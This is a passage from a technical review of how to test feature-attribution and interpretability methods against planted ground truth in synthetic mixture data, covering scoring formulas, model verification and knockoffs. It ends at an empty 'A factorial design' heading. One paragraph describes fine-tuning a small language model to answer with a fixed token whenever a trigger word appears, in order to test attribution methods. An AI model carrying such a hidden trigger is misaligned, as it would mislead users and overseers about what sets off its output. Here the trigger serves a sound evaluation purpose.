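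The independence condition is also a problem because SynthGauss satisfies it only within clusters. For two equally common clusters centred at (6, 0) and (0, 6), the features have a correlation of −0.9 in the combined data. With ten clusters, the correlation between any two of the first ten features is only about −0.08, but these features still identify which cluster a point came from, and therefore which rule applies.

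Even a correct version of the theorem would apply only to the most accurate model. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that the imperfect models that training produces have no such guarantee, and Akhavan Rahnama shows a trained network whose decision surface does not match the masks.

### What the SynthGauss scores measure

Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random baseline on 1,000 SynthGauss points, using a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. The table gives three of their measures. Feature agreement is the fraction of top-ranked features that an explanation shares with the reference, averaged over all list lengths. The prediction gap is the change in predicted probability after adding a little noise to the top-ranked features. This measure requires no reference explanation.

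| Method | Feature agreement, logistic regression | Rank correlation, logistic regression | Prediction gap, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.116 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.116 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.822 | 0.973 | 0.117 |
| Gradient × input | 0.555 | 0.895 | 0.109 |
| SHAP | 0.544 | 0.868 | 0.092 |
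| Random scores | 0.155 | 0.008 | 0.053 |

The main text describes a comparison with the planted explanations, but the appendix defines the reference as the coefficients of the logistic regression. These coefficients are the same for every point, so the test used one global answer instead of ten local ones. The perfect scores therefore do not show that any method recovered the masks.

This choice also explains the ranking. The gradient of a logistic regression's predicted probability p is p(1 − p) times its coefficients, so it ranks the features in the same order as the coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues ran integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline, which again leaves a multiple of the coefficients. SHAP and gradient × input also depend on each feature's value, so they can rank features differently even when computed correctly.

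The neural network could have represented different rules for different clusters, but Agarwal and colleagues did not compare its explanations with the masks. They measured only prediction gaps and stability (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly). *T-Explainer* (Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues, 2024) used the same generator to compare the stability of its own gradient-based method with that of other methods. Stability cannot replace a comparison with the masks, because a method that gave every point the same wrong explanation would be perfectly stable.

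### A feature that selects the rule

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, designed a data set with ten features in which x₁ comes from one of two equally common Gaussians, centred at 3 and −3. If x₁ comes from the Gaussian at 3, features 2 to 5 determine the label through the sum of their squares. Otherwise, features 6 to 9 do so through a sum of nonlinear functions. (A later passage in the paper swaps the two sets of features.) Chen and colleagues count x₁ as relevant at every point because it selects the rule, so each point has five relevant features. In SynthGauss, by contrast, a feature that identifies the cluster counts as relevant only if the mask happens to include it.

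Akhavan Rahnama objects that the two Gaussians meet near x₁ = 0, where all of features 2 to 9 could count as important. This is correct, but the overlap affects few points. If both Gaussians have variance 1, only 1.3% of points have a responsibility below 0.99 for their more likely component.

A more common difficulty is that x₁ has almost no local effect. At x₁ = 3, for example, a small change in x₁ does not affect which rule applies, so the best predictor's gradient with respect to x₁ is nearly zero. Even for a perfect model, the gradient would therefore miss x₁, one of the five true features, at most points.

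The scoring rule used by Chen and colleagues cannot detect this omission. For each point, they took the median rank that a method gave to the five true features. A perfect method ranks these features 1 to 5, so the median is 3, but the median is also 3 if a method ranks the other four first and x₁ last among all the features. Their own method, L2X, scored best on the switch data, but this does not show whether it found x₁.

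There is reason to doubt that it did. L2X trains one network to select features and another to predict the output from only those features. The choice of features can reveal which rule applies, so the predictor may not need the switching feature. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that methods of this kind, when they also penalise the number of selected features, favour leaving out a feature that only selects the rule. The paper extends the argument to L2X with a suitable limit on that number.

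Jethani and colleagues also generated three data sets in which the sign of x₁₁ selected the rule. L2X included x₁₁ for only 24%, 31% and 62% of the points. Their own method, REAL-X, included it for every point. REAL-X trains the predictor on random subsets of features so that the predictor cannot learn such a code. They give a medical example in which the blood level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's risk of death. An explanation that listed only the scan would omit the troponin level, which is the reason for relying on the scan.

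### How overlap blends the rules

When components overlap, a feature that only identifies the component can have a large gradient. Let gₖ(x) be the average label at x under the rule of component k. The prediction with the lowest squared error weights each rule by the responsibility of its component:

f(x) = Σₖ rₖ(x) gₖ(x)

For yes/no labels, gₖ is the probability of "yes" under rule k, and f is the overall probability. By the product rule, the gradient is

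∇f = Σₖ rₖ ∇gₖ + Σₖ gₖ ∇rₖ

The rule term, Σₖ rₖ∇gₖ, credits the features that the rules use. The membership term, Σₖ gₖ∇rₖ, credits features that change the probability of each component, even if no rule uses them.

With two components that share a covariance matrix Σ, the log odds of component 1 against component 2 have the constant gradient Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). The gradient of r₁ is r₁r₂ times this vector, and the gradient of r₂ is its negative. The membership term is therefore

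r₁r₂ (g₁ − g₂) Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

The part of the gradient that comes from changes in the component probabilities is zero wherever the two rules give the same prediction. For a given difference between the predictions, it is largest where the components are equally likely. It points along the weight vector of the best classifier for telling the components apart, so it can also assign importance to suppressor variables.

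In the following example, components A and B are equally common and have identity covariance, with means (m, 0) and (−m, 0). The label is y = x₂ in A and y = −x₂ in B, so the mask for both components contains only x₂. The difference between the responsibilities, r_A − r_B, is tanh(m·x₁), and the best prediction is

f(x) = tanh(m·x₁) · x₂

Its partial derivatives are

∂f/∂x₁ = m · x₂ · [1 − tanh²(m·x₁)]

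∂f/∂x₂ = tanh(m·x₁)

At m = 0.5 and the point (0.5, 1), tanh(0.25) is 0.24. The gradient is 0.24 for x₂ but 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.47 for x₁, a feature neither rule uses. The two planted rules partly cancel, so the gradient for x₂ is much smaller in magnitude than its slope of 1 or −1 in those rules.

The table shows the same calculation for other distances between the components. The last column gives the share of all points where x₁ has the larger absolute gradient, computed by numerical integration.

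| m | Bayes error for identifying the component | Gradient for x₁ at (m, 1) | Gradient for x₂ at (m, 1) | Points where x₁ has the larger gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.47 | 0.24 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.42 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | < 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

At m = 0.5, a test comparing the top-ranked feature with the mask would mark the exact gradient of the best possible model as wrong for 42% of points. At m = 3, the discrepancy disappears at the point (3, 1). It remains large near the boundary, with gradients of 2.75 for x₁ and 0.29 for x₂ at (0.1, 1), but few points lie there.

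### Methods that look beyond one component

Separating the components makes the mask suitable for gradients but not necessarily for other methods. Shapley values compare a prediction with average predictions over the whole mixture, including points that follow the other rule. In the example with m = 3, the prediction at (3, 1) is almost exactly 1. Given only x₁, the average prediction is 0, because x₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Given only x₂, it is also 0, because the two components are equally common and their rules cancel. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of ½, whether the averages are conditional or interventional.

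The credit for x₁ is reasonable, since changing x₁ from 3 to −3 would reverse the prediction. But that credit reflects the whole mixture, while the mask describes only one component. If the interventional calculation takes its comparison points only from component A, x₂ receives more than 0.99 and the mask is a suitable answer key again.

Methods that average over a neighbourhood can also cross the boundary. At (1, 1) with m = 3, the exact gradient is 0.03 for x₁ and 1.00 for x₂. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features, its expected scores are about 0.48 and 0.66. LIME can make the same kind of error if its random copies spread into the other component. A tester should therefore compare the size of the neighbourhood with the distance to the boundary as well as the distance between the centres.

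### When the mask is a fair answer key

A per-component mask is a fair answer key if nearly every point clearly belongs to one component, the method's comparison points come from that same component, and the question is which features matter within the component's rule. The model must also have learned the planted rules, which requires a separate check.

If the components overlap, the most direct correction is to replace the mask with an explanation of the blended prediction f. The tester knows every rₖ and gₖ, so can easily calculate the full gradient. For a method based on Shapley values, the tester can compute reference values from f using the method's own definition of missing features. The reference values then give x₁ the credit that definition implies.

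A tester who wants to keep the masks can score only points whose largest responsibility exceeds a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.99 keeps 98.7% of points at m = 3, 80% at m = 2 and 10% at m = 1. At m = 0.5 it keeps about one point in 50,000, so filtering is useful only when the overlap is small. The tester should report how many points remain, because the filter removes the ones that are hardest to explain.

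Another option is to give the model the component's index as an extra input. The best prediction is then gₖ(x), with no blending, and its gradient with respect to the original features follows the planted rule no matter how much the components overlap. But this changes the task, because the model no longer has to infer the component from the features.

If the switching feature matters to the user, the tester can keep two answer keys, one for the features in each rule and one for the features that identify the component. For each method, Jethani and colleagues report the overall recovery rate and, separately, how often the method selects the switching feature. This exposed an omission that the median rank would have hidden.

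## Checking that the model uses the planted mechanism

An explanation method describes a trained model, which may not use the mechanism planted in the data. A low recovery score can therefore mean that the method described the model incorrectly, or that it described the model correctly but the model had learned something else.

| Does the model use the planted mechanism? | Does the explanation describe the model correctly? | Recovery score |
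|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High |
| Yes | No | Low |
| No | Yes | Low |
| No | No | Usually low, but can be high |

The last case can produce a high score because some methods depend more on the data than on the model. A method that ranked features by their correlation with the label would score well on many planted rules, whatever the model computed.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues hold that an explanation should match what the model relies on, even if that is a spurious correlation. A tester who grades explanations against the mechanism planted in the data therefore needs evidence that the model uses that mechanism.

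### Accurate models that use other features

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), Faber and colleagues raised this problem for graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked points. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this argument with four features, A to D. The label depends only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model that uses C and D instead can still be very accurate, and a correct explanation of it would fail the test.

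Two models can have nearly the same accuracy while using different features. For example, a mixture might have two equally common components with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for features A and B, with independent noise of variance 1. Features C and D are copies of A and B with extra noise of standard deviation 0.2. The best classifier uses only A and B and has an error rate of 7.9%, while the best one that uses only C and D has an error rate of 8.3%. With 1,000 test points, the standard error of either estimate is about 0.9 percentage points, so test accuracy would not distinguish the two models. But their weights are proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which have a cosine of zero, so a perfect explanation of the second model would get a recovery score of zero.

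Published benchmarks have the same weakness. In one popular test for graph networks, the planted explanation is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so do the square alone and the triangle alone. A network may therefore need only part of the planted shape.

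*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) allows for several valid explanations by comparing each answer with all of them and keeping the best match. A correct explanation of a model that uses C and D then gets full marks, but so does an incorrect one that names A and B for the same model.

### The blame problem

A tester who sees a poor score does not know whether to blame the explanation or the model, which Akhavan Rahnama calls the "blame problem". The main example uses SynthGauss-style data with two features and four Gaussian clusters. For the top-left cluster, the mask gives the horizontal feature no importance, but at the nearest part of its decision boundary, the trained network separates the points by that feature. An explanation that credited the feature would be marked wrong against the mask even though it described the network correctly.

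Even the best possible predictor can depend on features that only identify the cluster, so the mismatch is not necessarily a training failure. The example is a single plot, which shows that such mismatches occur but not how often.

A method's score can depend heavily on the model being explained. *XAI-Units* fine-tuned two versions of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to reply with a fixed token whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. One version responded to the trigger more reliably than the other. The experiment measured how much of each method's attribution fell on the trigger word. Feature ablation, which removes one word at a time and records the change in output, scored 0.08 on the less reliable version and 1.00 on the other. The score for sampled Shapley values rose from 0.06 to 0.67. The methods and the planted answer were the same in both tests, so the difference came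 from the model. All five methods kept their ranking, which suggests that rankings can hold even when an imperfect model changes the scores.

### Fitted mixtures that miss components

A model can miss the planted structure even if it has exactly the right form. In five fits by Laine and Tomlin, the model used only about 12 of 20 components, although training had converged each time and the starting parameters came from the same distribution as the true ones. Laine and Tomlin attribute the failure to poor starting points.

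Laine and Tomlin used typical sets to measure how far the fitted models departed from the true mixture. For single points, the typical set of a density contains the points whose log density is close to its average. They set the margin so that about 95% of a density's own samples fell inside. Between 93% and 96% of the true mixture's samples fell in each fitted model's typical set, but only 34% to 43% of the fitted models' samples fell in the true mixture's. The fitted models assigned high density to the nearly empty space between the true components.

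The first comparison checks only whether the model accounts for the data, and all five models passed. To detect missing components, a tester also has to sample from the model and compare the samples with the truth. A correct explanation of any of these models would include about 12 groups, so it would fail if scored against an answer key that lists 20.

Laine and Tomlin's remedy was to keep only points typical of all five models. About 40% of the 5,000 samples they drew from the models remained, and 95% of these were typical of the true mixture. This recovers the region where the data lie, which helps to detect anomalies, as they intended. But it does not recover the individual components, so it does not fix a test of explanations.

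### Remedies and their costs

A tester can remove the ambiguity in four main ways.

| Remedy | Main cost | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the exact Bayes rule | Little, since the formulas follow from the mixture | Evidence about trained models |
| Build the model by hand | A new design for each mechanism | The internal structure that training produces |
| Train a model, then verify it | Repeated training and several checks | Certainty, since the checks can miss a departure |
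| Define the truth by intervening on the trained model | Extra model evaluations for every feature and point | Evidence about whether the planted mechanism was recovered |

### Explaining the exact rule

The exact rule is easy to write as a model. If the components share a covariance matrix Σ, the responsibilities are

rₖ(x) = exp(aₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ(x)), where aₖ(x) = μₖᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ

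With equal covariances, the model is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. If the covariances differ, the model also needs the squares and products of the features as inputs. Methods that require gradients can run on it, and the tester can compute its exact Shapley values as described earlier. If a method's output differs from the reference values for its own definition, the model cannot be the cause.

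However, a method that succeeds on the exact rule may still fail on a trained network. The exact rule is smooth and contains no estimation errors, while a trained network has small random weights on noise features and can give arbitrary outputs far from the data.

### Building the model by hand

*XAI-Units* pairs synthetic tabular data with networks whose weights the developers set themselves, so the mechanism is known and the predictions are perfect. *AttributionLab* (2023) likewise builds models from designed neural modules. Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generates transparent classifiers whose reason for each decision is known by design. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that Guidotti's classifiers suit only methods that work from inputs and outputs, not from a learned model's internals.

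The guarantee holds only when the hand-built classifier is the model being explained. Akhavan Rahnama describes researchers who used Guidotti's generator to label 1,000 points and then trained a logistic regression on them. The generator's importance scores did not fully match the regression, so a disagreement between an explanation and those scores could again come from either the explanation method or the trained model.

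*XAI-Units* also trains ordinary networks on its data, with five random initialisations for each test. The table compares attribution errors on the two kinds of network. The first three rows give mean squared errors, and the last row uses a measure that penalises credit given to irrelevant features.

| Planted behaviour | Method | Error, hand-built network | Error, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
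| One feature sets another's weight | Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| One feature cancels another | Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| One feature cancels another | Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Some features are irrelevant | DeepLIFT | 62.9 | 0.002 |

Most methods did worse on trained networks, as expected if those networks had not fully learned the planted behaviour. Gradient-based methods were an exception: they did not do worse on cancellation. The reason can be seen in a simplified network, f(x, c) = max(0, x − 10c), where x lies between 0 and 1 and c is 0 or 1. At x = 0.5 and c = 1, the output and both derivatives are 0. The output is also 0 all the way from the baseline (0, 0) to this point, so integrated gradients give both features a score of 0. The Shapley calculation also includes x without c, where the output is 0.5, and returns 0.25 for x and −0.25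 for c. The developers suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish.

DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features. Its result exposed a bug in Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, which applied one normalisation step at the wrong output stage. Fixing the bug reduced DeepLIFT's error on the hand-built network from 62.9 to zero. On the trained network the error had been only 0.002, so a test on that network alone would have missed the bug.

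Hand-built networks are therefore useful for isolating faults, but results on them do not predict how a method will perform on a trained network. In the cancellation test, integrated gradients were almost three times as inaccurate on hand-built networks as on trained ones.

### Training a model and verifying it

High accuracy is a weak check, as the model using C and D showed. *XAI-Units* gives another example, using images of shapes on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every shape appeared equally often on every background. In the imbalanced version, some shapes appeared more often on particular backgrounds, so a network could use the background as a shortcut. A convolutional network reached 86% accuracy on the balanced images, with about 95% of the attribution inside the shape. On the imbalanced images it reached 93%, with only about half of the attribution inside the shape.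 The seven-point difference may be chance, because accuracy varied a lot between the five runs, but the network that relied more on the background did not score lower.

A stricter check compares the model's probabilities qₖ(x) with the exact responsibilities. When the label y is the component, the model's average log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by

E[log r_y(x) − log q_y(x)] = E[Σₖ rₖ(x) log(rₖ(x)/qₖ(x))]

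The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the probabilities agree everywhere that data can occur. In the example with A, B, C and D, the two models' error rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points, but their probabilities near the decision boundary typically differ by about 13 percentage points, because the extra noise in C and D changes the log odds by about 0.54.

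To find out which features the model uses, the tester can redraw one feature from its exact distribution given the others and record how much the output changes. Given C, the standard deviation of A is about 0.2. Raising A by that amount while holding the other features fixed raises the log odds by 0.4 in the model that uses A and B, but has no effect in the model that uses C and D. A much larger change would create combinations that neither model saw in training, as would any change to A alone if C were an exact copy of A.

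Repeating training with different random seeds guards against an unlucky run. In one *XAI-Units* test, where a feature's zero value carries information, the trained networks' mean squared prediction error averaged 1.10 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.02. Five nonnegative errors can vary this much only if one run accounts for most of the total. Agreement between runs does not prove success, though, since all five of Laine and Tomlin's fits failed in the same way.

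Testers who discard models that fail these checks should report how many they discarded. Their results then apply only to models that learned the planted mechanism, which may be easier to explain than the rest.

### Taking the truth from the trained model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do not need to check that the model uses the planted mechanism, because they measure what the trained model does when one part of its input changes. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird images in which the combination of parts, such as beak and wings, determines the class. They define a part's importance as the model's output for the whole bird minus its output with that part removed. The model was trained on images that included birds with missing parts, so it is already familiar with such changes. For one test they turn the birds into silhouettes, and for another they convert each outline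 into a time series of distances from the bird's centre.

Their tabular test has three features, each with values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The label is positive when

s(x) = 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

They trained a network with three layers of 128 units on about 4 million samples. It reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98. (The grid has only about 1.03 million different points, so most test points probably also appeared in training.) The true importance of a feature is the fall in the network's output when that feature decreases by one level:

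gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by 0.01)

Similarity is the sum, over all features, of the smaller of the true and estimated scores. If each set of scores adds up to 1, a perfect match has a similarity of 1.

| Method | Similarity to the one-step truth |
|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute value) | 0.98 |
| LORE (learns a rule-based model near the input) | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
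| KernelSHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

No method exceeded 0.38 on the silhouettes. On the time series, RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records the output, scored highest at 0.52, while KernelSHAP scored 0.007. The models for these tests were less accurate, with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this does not affect the ground truth, because the ground truth describes the model's behaviour whether or not its predictions are correct. They are right about model truth, but the scores then provide no evidence that a method can recover a mechanism planted in the data.

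### Why small steps favour gradients

For a smooth model, the effect of lowering feature j by a small step h is

f(x) − f(x − heⱼ) = h ∂f/∂xⱼ − (h²/2) ∂²f/∂xⱼ² + …

where eⱼ changes only feature j. At h = 0.01, the first term usually dominates, so the true scores are almost proportional to the gradient. The gradient's near-perfect result mostly confirms that a derivative predicts the effect of a small change. On the silhouettes, where the intervention removes a whole part, the gradient scored only 0.38.

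The point (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) shows the effect on other methods. The table lists the scores from each calculation on s(x), before the threshold, scaled to sum to 1.

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Similarity to the one-step truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step decrease | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.996 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

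The third row is calculated exactly, yet its similarity is close to the scores of KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in the experiment, where all three replaced features with 0 or compared them with 0. One point cannot explain averages over a test set, but it shows that a correct attribution can score this low. The Shapley values measure how much each feature contributes to raising s from 0 to 0.70, while the one-step truth measures how sensitive s is to a small change. If the truth were instead defined as the fall in s after setting a feature to 0, the Shapley values would score 1 and the gradient 0.66.

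Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. If f = max(x₁, x₂) and both features are 1, lowering either one alone leaves the output at 1. Both features then get a true importance of zero, although the output depends on them.

In the tabular test, the best classifier that ignores x₃ would get about 93% of uniformly spread points right, so an F1 score of 0.98 is good evidence that the network uses x₃. But the score does not measure how strongly the output depends on x₃ at a given point. Multiplying s(x) − 0.6 by the positive factor 1 + 5x₃ leaves every predicted class unchanged, so the original and rescaled functions are both 100% accurate. At (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), however, the rescaling raises the gradient share of x₃ from 0.22 to 0.36, which moves it from last place to a near tie for first with x₂.

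Labels set by a fixed threshold determine only which side of the boundary each point belongs on. In a mixture with overlapping components, the responsibilities also give the correct probability at every point, so the tester can detect a model that predicts the right classes but depends on the features in the wrong way.

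## Running the test and scoring recovery

Once the tester has an answer key and has checked the model, they give each explanation a recovery score. The formula depends on whether the method returns feature scores, an assignment of points to components, or a set of directions. The tester also needs controls to interpret the score, since 0.8 can be excellent under one formula and close to chance under another.

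### Scores for features

In this example, the first three of six features are relevant.

| Feature | Exact Shapley value | Method's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.02 |

Precision among the top k is the fraction of the k highest-scoring features that are relevant. The method's top three are features 1, 4 and 2, so its precision is 2/3. Random scores would have an expected precision of 1/2, because half the features are relevant.

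The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random relevant feature scores higher than a random irrelevant one, with ties counting half. The relevant feature scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Random scores give an average AUC of 0.5 regardless of how many features are relevant.

The correlation between the two columns is 0.73. Doubling all the method's scores would not change it, so a test of how accurately a method estimates Shapley values should also report the mean absolute error, which is 0.095 here.

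AUC can be high even when the top-ranked features are irrelevant. If 5 of 100 features are relevant and a method ranks them 11th to 15th, each relevant feature outscores 85 of the 95 irrelevant ones. The AUC is 0.89, but precision among the top five is zero.

### Scores for component assignments

The names that a clustering method gives its groups are arbitrary, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares pairs of points. Let H be the number of pairs, P the number that share a true component, Q the number that the method groups together, and T the number that meet both conditions. Then

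ARI = (T − PQ/H) / [(P + Q)/2 − PQ/H]

PQ/H is the value of T expected by chance. A perfect grouping scores 1, and random groupings average 0. Suppose points 1 to 3 come from one component and points 4 to 6 from another, and a method returns the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then H = 15, P = 6, Q = 7 and T = 4, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, although only one point is in the wrong group.

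Overlap lowers the highest score that any method can be expected to reach. For two equally common components with the same covariance and Bayes error e, the best possible classifier has an ARI of about (1 − 2e)² in a large sample. At Δ = 2 this is only 0.47, so a clustering method that scores 0.45 is close to the maximum.

### Scores for learned directions

To score directions, the tester computes the absolute cosine between each learned direction wⱼ and each true direction dᵢ, then pairs them so that no direction appears twice. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic benchmark for sparse autoencoders, report the average over the matched pairs:

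score = (1/m) Σ |wⱼᵀdᵢ|, where m is the number of pairs

A simpler rule gives each direction its nearest match and allows repeats. The table shows how this can inflate the score for three true directions at right angles. The near-copies in the second row are (1, 0, 0), (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (0.96, 0, 0.28).

| Learned directions | Nearest true match for each learned direction | Nearest learned match for each true direction | One-to-one matching |
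|---|---|---|---|
| d₁, d₂ and d₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three near-copies of d₁ | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| The average of d₁ and d₂, and d₃ twice | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Matching each learned direction to its closest true component rewards duplicates, while matching each true component to its closest learned direction gives a merged direction credit for both of its parts. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses the second approach, counting a feature as recovered if at least one neuron aligns with it.

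A strict threshold does not always prevent double counting. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that Korznikov and colleagues counted a direction as recovered if its best cosine exceeded 0.8, without one-to-one matching. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical direction has a neighbour at an absolute cosine of about 0.36. A learned direction midway between them would have a cosine of 0.82 with each, so it could count as recovering both.

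The inflation may be small in practice. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs from different training runs, the two rules gave the same cosine for the vast majority of features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) use a stricter rule in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, accepting a pair only if each direction is the other's nearest match.

An average cosine also can't show how many features have close matches. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports settings where the median best cosine was 0.47 to 0.73 but at most 3.6% of the planted features had a match above 0.95. A tester should therefore report both the average and the share above a threshold. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), which matches text descriptions of features, sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of similarity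 among unrelated pairs. For synthetic directions, the tester can calculate such a threshold from the cosines between random directions.

Cosines do not show whether a learned feature is active on the right points. For that, the tester can treat its activity as a prediction of the true feature's activity and compute

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a true feature is active on 100 of 10,000 points and the learned one on 160, including 80 of those 100. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.62. Plain accuracy would be 99%, the same as for a learned feature that is never active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score each learned feature against its nearest true feature. Duplicates can all score well this way, so the paper also reports uniqueness, the number of different true features matched divided by the number of learned features. Three copies of one feature have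 a uniqueness of 1/3.

If a component varies equally in every direction within a plane, no pair of axes in that plane is more correct than another, so the tester should compare the planes. With orthonormal bases U and V for two r-dimensional subspaces, the average squared cosine between them is ‖UᵀV‖²/r, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Rotating the axes by 45° within the plane lowers their individual cosines to 0.71 but leaves this score at 1.

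### Controls

Scoring a random explanation shows what score to expect by chance. For attributions, the tester can shuffle each explanation's scores among the features. For directions, the tester can draw a random set of the same size. In the example with 3,200 directions, such a set would typically have a nearest-match cosine of about 0.36.

A baseline that doesn't use the model, such as each feature's correlation with the label, can show that an answer key is too easy. Shi and colleagues describe such a case from a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who tested whether SAE features could reconstruct the board from a chess-playing model's activations. At an early layer that held little board information, the reconstruction score was 0.52 because many pieces were still on their starting squares. Excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01.

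The oracle described earlier shows the best score that the sample allows. A second kind of oracle, which returns the planted answer, tests the scoring formula. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built an artificial SAE with exact feature directions and activity. One widely used score, spurious correlation removal, ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. A score that ranks the right answer below imperfect ones should not be used to compare methods.

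Null datasets contain no planted structure, so every finding is a false positive. The tester can make one by shuffling the labels or drawing all points from a single component. The usual scores don't work here because precision is always zero and AUC has no relevant features to rank. With only one true component, the ARI is zero for any answer with more than one group and 0/0 for the correct answer. Instead, the tester should count how often the method reports a feature or an extra cluster. For attributions, the tester can take the largest absolute score from each null dataset and use the 95th percentile of these scores as a cutoff. The network may have memorised noise in the null data, so a false positive may come from the model rather than the explanation method.

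### Planted irrelevant features and knockoffs

A tester can also plant irrelevant features in data that contain real structure. Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) did this in *Knockoffs for the Mass* to test knockoffs, a procedure that limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. They use the conditional definition of irrelevance given earlier, so a suppressor variable counts as relevant.

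1. Create an artificial copy of each feature without using the labels. Swapping any features with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged.
2. Train a model on the originals and copies together. For each feature, compute Wⱼ, the importance of the original minus that of the copy. If the feature is irrelevant, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive.
3. Select every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold at which (1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) is at most the target FDR.

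The third step works because the number of irrelevant features below −t indicates how many irrelevant features lie above t. If 12 features lie above t and one lies below −t, the ratio is 2/12 = 0.17, which meets a target of 0.2.

For a Gaussian mixture, Roquero Gimenez and colleagues pick a component k for each point x, using the responsibilities as probabilities. They then draw the copy from a Gaussian with

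mean: x − DₖΣₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

covariance: 2Dₖ − DₖΣₖ⁻¹Dₖ

Dₖ is a diagonal matrix that controls how much the copies differ from the originals. If Dₖ is zero, each copy equals its original, so every Wⱼ is zero. The FDR guarantee still holds, but the procedure selects nothing.

In the main experiment, the data came from three Gaussian components with 30 features, and a logistic rule used only the first ten. The other 20 were irrelevant; ten of them were correlated with the first ten, and the rest were independent. Over 40 repetitions with a target FDR of 0.2, the observed rate was 0.18 when the fitted mixture had three components and 0.56 when it had one. The standard error of a 40-run average of proportions cannot be much above 0.08, so the 0.56 rate is too far above the target to be due to chance.

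The single Gaussian failed because its covariance matrix, computed from all three components together, made the features look almost independent. The copies of the correlated irrelevant features therefore lost their correlation with the relevant features and had importance scores near zero. The originals scored well above their copies, so the procedure selected them.

The fitted number of components need not always match the true number. In another test, the data came from a mixture of heavy-tailed t distributions, and the procedure controlled the FDR if the fitted Gaussian mixture had enough components.

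The way importance is measured affects power, the share of relevant features found. Roquero Gimenez and colleagues generated labels from polynomials and used mixtures of 5, 10 and 20 components. Permutation importance lost power as the number of components grew, because shuffling a feature creates points that belong to no component. Replacing a feature with its knockoff keeps the points within the data distribution. Their best measure, Swap Integral, moves each feature towards and past its knockoff and averages the loss of accuracy along the way. Its power stayed high in all three mixtures, and the FDR stayed at or below the target for every measure.

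### A factorial design

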